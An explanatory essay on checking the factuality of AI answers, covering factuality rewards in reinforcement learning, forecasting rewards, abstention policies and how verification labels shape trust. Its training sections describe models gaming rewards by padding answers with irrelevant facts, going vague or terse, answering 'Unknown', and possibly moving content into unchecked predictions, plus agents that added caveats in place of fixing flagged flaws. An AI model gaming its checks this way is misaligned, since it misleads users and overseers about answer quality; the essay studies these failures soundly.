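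In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering in six days, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, but the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same weak designs. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work, but a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

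### The case for and against checking the premises

Checking premises takes little effort, and it can overturn advice without an expert. If the model had given the owners' price as $1,000 million and the signed offer was for $1,300 million, a lookup would find the error in milliseconds, and the model's own probabilities would then favour building. Many bad recommendations probably rest on a wrong price, an outdated law or a product that no longer exists. The intelligence standards are based on a similar hope that analysts who have to show their evidence and assumptions will make fewer avoidable mistakes.

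Checking the premises may lead readers to think the conclusion has been checked too. A report that shows "3 of 3 amounts verified" beside "Apple should buy" looks like an endorsement, although none of the three verdicts is relevant to the 70% or the missing licence. This becomes more misleading as the filter improves, because the bad advice that still gets through has all its facts right.

Both sides can be right. Suppose half of all recommendations are good, and a checker finds a false premise in 10% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. If a recommendation fails the check, the chance that it is good falls from 50% to 20%, but if it passes, the chance rises only to 60%. The check therefore gives a stronger reason to send advice back than to follow it.

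A checker can show this difference by labelling each of the three amounts "supported" and the recommendation itself "insufficient". It can then add that buying is better than building only if buying raises the chance of success by more than 13 points, and that the answer covers no other options. The note about other options may well prompt a manager to ask about a licence.

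## What a partial check is worth in training and oversight

Developers and supervisors often want a single score for a whole answer, and that score depends on how the checker counts claims it hasn't judged. Suppose an answer has ten claims. Six are about the past, and the checker supports all of them. The other four are predictions, which the filter discards before any search. *Factual precision*, the share of judged claims that the checker supports, is 6/6, or 100%. *Coverage*, the share of all claims that the checker judges, is 6/10, or 60%.

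| How the four predictions count | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 6/6 = 100% |
| As wrong | 6/10 = 60% |
| As unknown | between 60% and 100% |

The last row shows the uncertainty most accurately, and its range narrows as the predictions resolve. If three of the four come true, the final score is 90%. Most factuality scores work like the first row when the filter removes a prediction and like the second when it doesn't. VeriScore, for example, gives a true claim without search support the same label as a false one, so it will usually count a prediction that the filter misses as an error.

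These conventions can affect a score more than the model does. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested a model that had learned to answer so briefly that most of its answers contained no checkable claim. Its precision on one set of questions was 0.101 when they counted those answers as zero and 0.781 when they left them out. After training, another model's accuracy on the short questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but it declined more questions, and the share of all questions it got right fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts and abstention rates with every score. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) adds that a weak system can look trustworthy by being vague, so researchers should also measure how much detail an answer keeps.

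### Turning a factuality score into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a score called the *reward*, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use VeriScore to calculate the reward

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu J.$$

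Here $T$ is the number of claims VeriScore checks and $F$ is the number it finds supported. The first term is roughly precision, and the second rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the last two terms.

The table shows what Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, learned from different versions of this reward. The last column shows how often a stronger judge preferred its answers over the original model's.

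| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factuality scores and the least popular answers, because the model added correct statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model with almost no knowledge of the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The judge's preference largely fixed this problem and lowered precision by less than two points compared with rewarding precision alone.

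*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward: 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. This training cut the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in false claims. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, also hardly changed, going from 54.7 to 53.9. With VeriScore as the reward instead, the AlpacaEval score fell to 42.2 and the answers became more general and superficial. However, the model earned the simpler reward with very short, uninformative answers unless training also penalised it enough for departing from its original behaviour.

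Liu and Wang's reward adds 0.4 for a correct claim and subtracts 0.6 for a wrong one, so making a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. Their trained model's accuracy on biographies was 65.9%, compared with 45.7% for the original. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, reward "I don't know" directly. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$, which is 65% for $r=0.3$. Moderate values of $r$ reduced wrong answers to multiple-choice questions without much loss of accuracy, but the method worked less well on open-ended questions.

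The gains in accuracy may not be reliable. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five training methods, including the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and compared them on the same model and tests. None made the model substantially more factual. However, they ran the Chen and Kulikov method for only a tenth of the original training, so longer training might have reproduced the gains. Their results on irrelevant claims are also mixed. The reward rose with the number of correct but irrelevant claims, but the untrained model made such claims too. Removing them reduced the number of supported claims per biography by 1.4 for the untrained model and 1.1 for the trained one. These rewards therefore allow off-topic padding, which became a serious problem in some experiments but not all.

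### Would a model move its content into unchecked claims?

These experiments measured shorter, vaguer and less relevant answers, but not whether a model starts making more predictions, counterfactuals and recommendations because the checker skips them. That shift is still a conjecture, but the arithmetic gives some reason to take it seriously.

Suppose an answer has six claims about the past and one is wrong. The precision term in the reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues is then 5/7, or 0.71. If the model replaces the wrong claim with a prediction that the filter discards, the term rises to 5/6, or 0.83. Deleting the claim has the same effect, so precision alone doesn't favor adding a prediction. But the judge's preference term, which stopped the model from padding its answers, could encourage it to speculate if the judge rates fuller answers higher. The reward for avoiding contradictions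 has a similar gap, because no document from 2026 can contradict a claim about Apple's expenses in fiscal 2027.

Experiments on other tasks show that models can exploit such gaps. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training with an imperfect verifier sometimes increased the share of answers the verifier accepted while the share of correct answers fell. In another of the three starting conditions, both shares rose throughout the recorded period. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when a reward teaches a model to make claims it can't support, using small models on code, school mathematics and an artificial task. It is unknown whether its results apply to open-ended answers.

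Liu and Wang's reward uses a second model to rate how verifiable an answer's claims are, and gives −1 to any answer that scores too low, however accurate the rest of it is. A model trained this way would probably learn to avoid predictions, which is safe but unhelpful to users who ask for them.

A direct test could borrow its design from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which compares an exact reward with seven flawed versions, each with an error at one stage of the checking. Researchers would ask about events that happened after the model's training data ended but whose outcomes they now know. They would then train three copies of the model:

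- one with a factuality reward that discards predictions;
- one with the same reward plus a score for each prediction, based on the known outcome;
- one with only the judge's preference.

People who didn't know which copy had written an answer would count its predictions, counterfactuals and recommendations. If the conjecture is right, these would increase most in the first copy, especially on topics where the original model often makes factual errors. The researchers should also score the first copy's predictions for accuracy, since making more predictions is not a problem if they are correct. An easier first step would be to count such claims in answers from the trained models that Amatya and colleagues have released, although biographies contain few predictions.

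### Training on forecasts that have resolved

A developer can also reward predictions directly once their outcomes are known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the negative Brier score as the reward. In one version of the training, a missing forecast receives −0.25, the same as an answer of 50%. Giving an event's true chance earns at least −0.25 on average, so a model can't raise its expected reward by skipping the question instead. A factuality reward that discards predictions, by contrast, does not depend on them.

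*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for evidence and forecast 1,028 events from Polymarket. On later events, which often had several possible outcomes, the one it rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Its Brier score, which here adds up the errors for all of a question's outcomes, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome equal probability would have scored 0.771. The gains came both from finding better evidence and from turning it into better probabilities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models trained with each of several scoring formulas had better Brier scores and calibration than the original model on 965 new questions.

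The first difficulty is delay, since claim (b), about Apple's expenses in fiscal 2027, can't produce a reward until autumn 2027. Researchers therefore train on events that have already happened but are new to the model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes how a program turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions about such events. More than 40% of the questions the program had selected contained the answer until another step removed it, and training without that step made the model worse. Ye and colleagues save time by asking about each event on several dates before it resolves, which gave them 3,965 forecasting tasks but only 1,028 outcomes to learn from.

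Rewards from single outcomes are also noisy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 0.9 scores better than the correct forecast of 0.7 whenever the event happens. Its average squared-error penalty is still higher (0.25 compared with 0.21), but it takes many questions for that difference to outweigh luck. Ye and colleagues found that dividing each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, a common step in this kind of training, also made the probabilities worse.

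Forecasting rewards can produce empty answers too. For open-ended questions, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* first used a reward of $2q-q^2$ for a right answer with stated confidence $q$ and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, scores only 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" with zero confidence always scores 0. The trained model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer raised the guess's average score to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

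This training also improved the model's calibration on tests of general knowledge and science, so practice on forecasts may also improve its calibration on claims that nobody scores. Counterfactuals such as claim (c), about what Apple would have earned with a smaller research budget, still have no outcome to train on.

### Pass, block or send to a person

When a checker abstains in everyday use, somebody has to decide whether to let the claim through, remove it or send it to a reviewer. The best choice depends on how often such claims are wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

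Suppose a checker abstains on 100 claims, of which 30 are wrong. Acting on a wrong claim costs $200, rejecting a correct one costs $50, and each review costs $15. If the claims are about past facts, a reviewer can look for other sources and might catch 80% of the errors while rejecting 10% of the correct claims. A reviewer can't look up how a prediction will turn out, so suppose they catch only 40% of the predictions that will turn out wrong and reject 20% of the others.

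| Policy | Wrong claims let through | Correct claims withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Block | 0 | 70 | $3,500 |
| Review, past facts | 6 | 7 | $3,050 |
| Review, predictions | 18 | 14 | $5,800 |

With these invented numbers, it is worth paying a reviewer to check missing facts but not predictions. A checker that returned "insufficient" for both would send the reviewer a mixture of the two. The cost of a wrong claim matters just as much. If it were only $20, passing everything would cost $600 and be by far the cheapest policy.

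Blocking every answer the checker abstains on would often work less well in practice than the table suggests. On the FinanceBench questions, VeriFin abstained on up to half of a model's answers, and a company that blocked those would have withheld many correct ones. If someone asked how Apple should approach AI, blocking every abstention would leave only last year's operating expenses in the answer. Passing a prediction with a probability and a clear "not checked" label is usually more useful, provided that a person reads the label. If an AI agent acts on the answer automatically, the label offers no protection, so high-stakes claims need to be blocked or reviewed.

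### Whether labels on some claims change trust in the rest

Putting warnings on some false news headlines can make people more likely to believe headlines that have no warning. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people 24 headlines each, half of them false. Some participants saw warnings on half of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. Compared with participants who saw no warnings, they trusted the marked headlines slightly less and rated the unmarked ones as more accurate.

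This inference can be reasonable. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers examine 40% of each kind and mark the false ones they find. That leaves 50 true and 30 false headlines unmarked, so an unmarked headline has a 62.5% chance of being true. If the fact-checkers also mark the true headlines they examined, 30 of each kind remain unmarked and the chance returns to 50%. In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would share, and adding "TRUE" labels removed the effect and slightly reversed it.

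By the same reasoning, "verified" labels alone should make people trust the remaining claims *less*, because 30 true and 50 false headlines would have no label. In the ten-claim answer, though, the predictions have no label because they are predictions, and readers may not know that the missing label is unrelated to whether they will come true. None of these experiments labeled part of a chatbot's answer "verified" and measured trust in the rest, so the risk that six verified facts make readers trust the four predictions more is plausible but unmeasured.

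Studies of other labels give conflicting results. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabelled images. The paper also reports that an earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no such effect.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence ratings and source labels for chatbot answers with 5,151 people. The labels had small effects on trust, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. In interviews before the test, one of the eight people interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had "double-checked" the answer. A "verified" badge on a whole answer would encourage that misunderstanding even more.

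Links to evidence seem to help more than general cautions. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial with 400 people in which disclaimers and highlighted uncertainty reduced reliance on wrong answers in some conditions but generally didn't help people tell when to rely on the model.

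### A report for each claim

A checker can avoid the ambiguity of missing labels by labeling every claim, including those its filter would normally discard. For the invented reply about Apple, the report could begin with "4 claims: 1 supported, 0 refuted, 3 without a verdict. Precision 100%, coverage 25%" and then list the claims.

| Claim | Type | Verdict | Reason for abstaining | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
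| (a) Operating expenses were $62,151 million in fiscal 2025 | Past fact | Supported | None | Open the filing |
| (b) They will exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027 | Prediction | Not yet | The accounts don't exist | Store a probability and check in autumn 2027 |
| (c) Income would have been higher with 2023 research spending | Counterfactual | Insufficient | The record doesn't show how research affects sales | Judge whether the cut would have reduced sales by less than 2.4% |
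| (d) Apple should buy AI technology | Strategic judgment | Insufficient | The reply names no goal and compares only two options | Ask for the goal and other options |

The tone of a reply does not reliably show readers which claims need checking. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that did express doubt were wrong more often, 64.0% of the time compared with 40.2% for the rest, but that difference is too small to rely on.

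Developers could use the same table for training. They could reward claim (a) immediately and (b) in 2027, but would give no reward for (c) or (d). By counting claims like (c) and (d) throughout training, they could see whether the model made more of them as the reward for checked facts went up.
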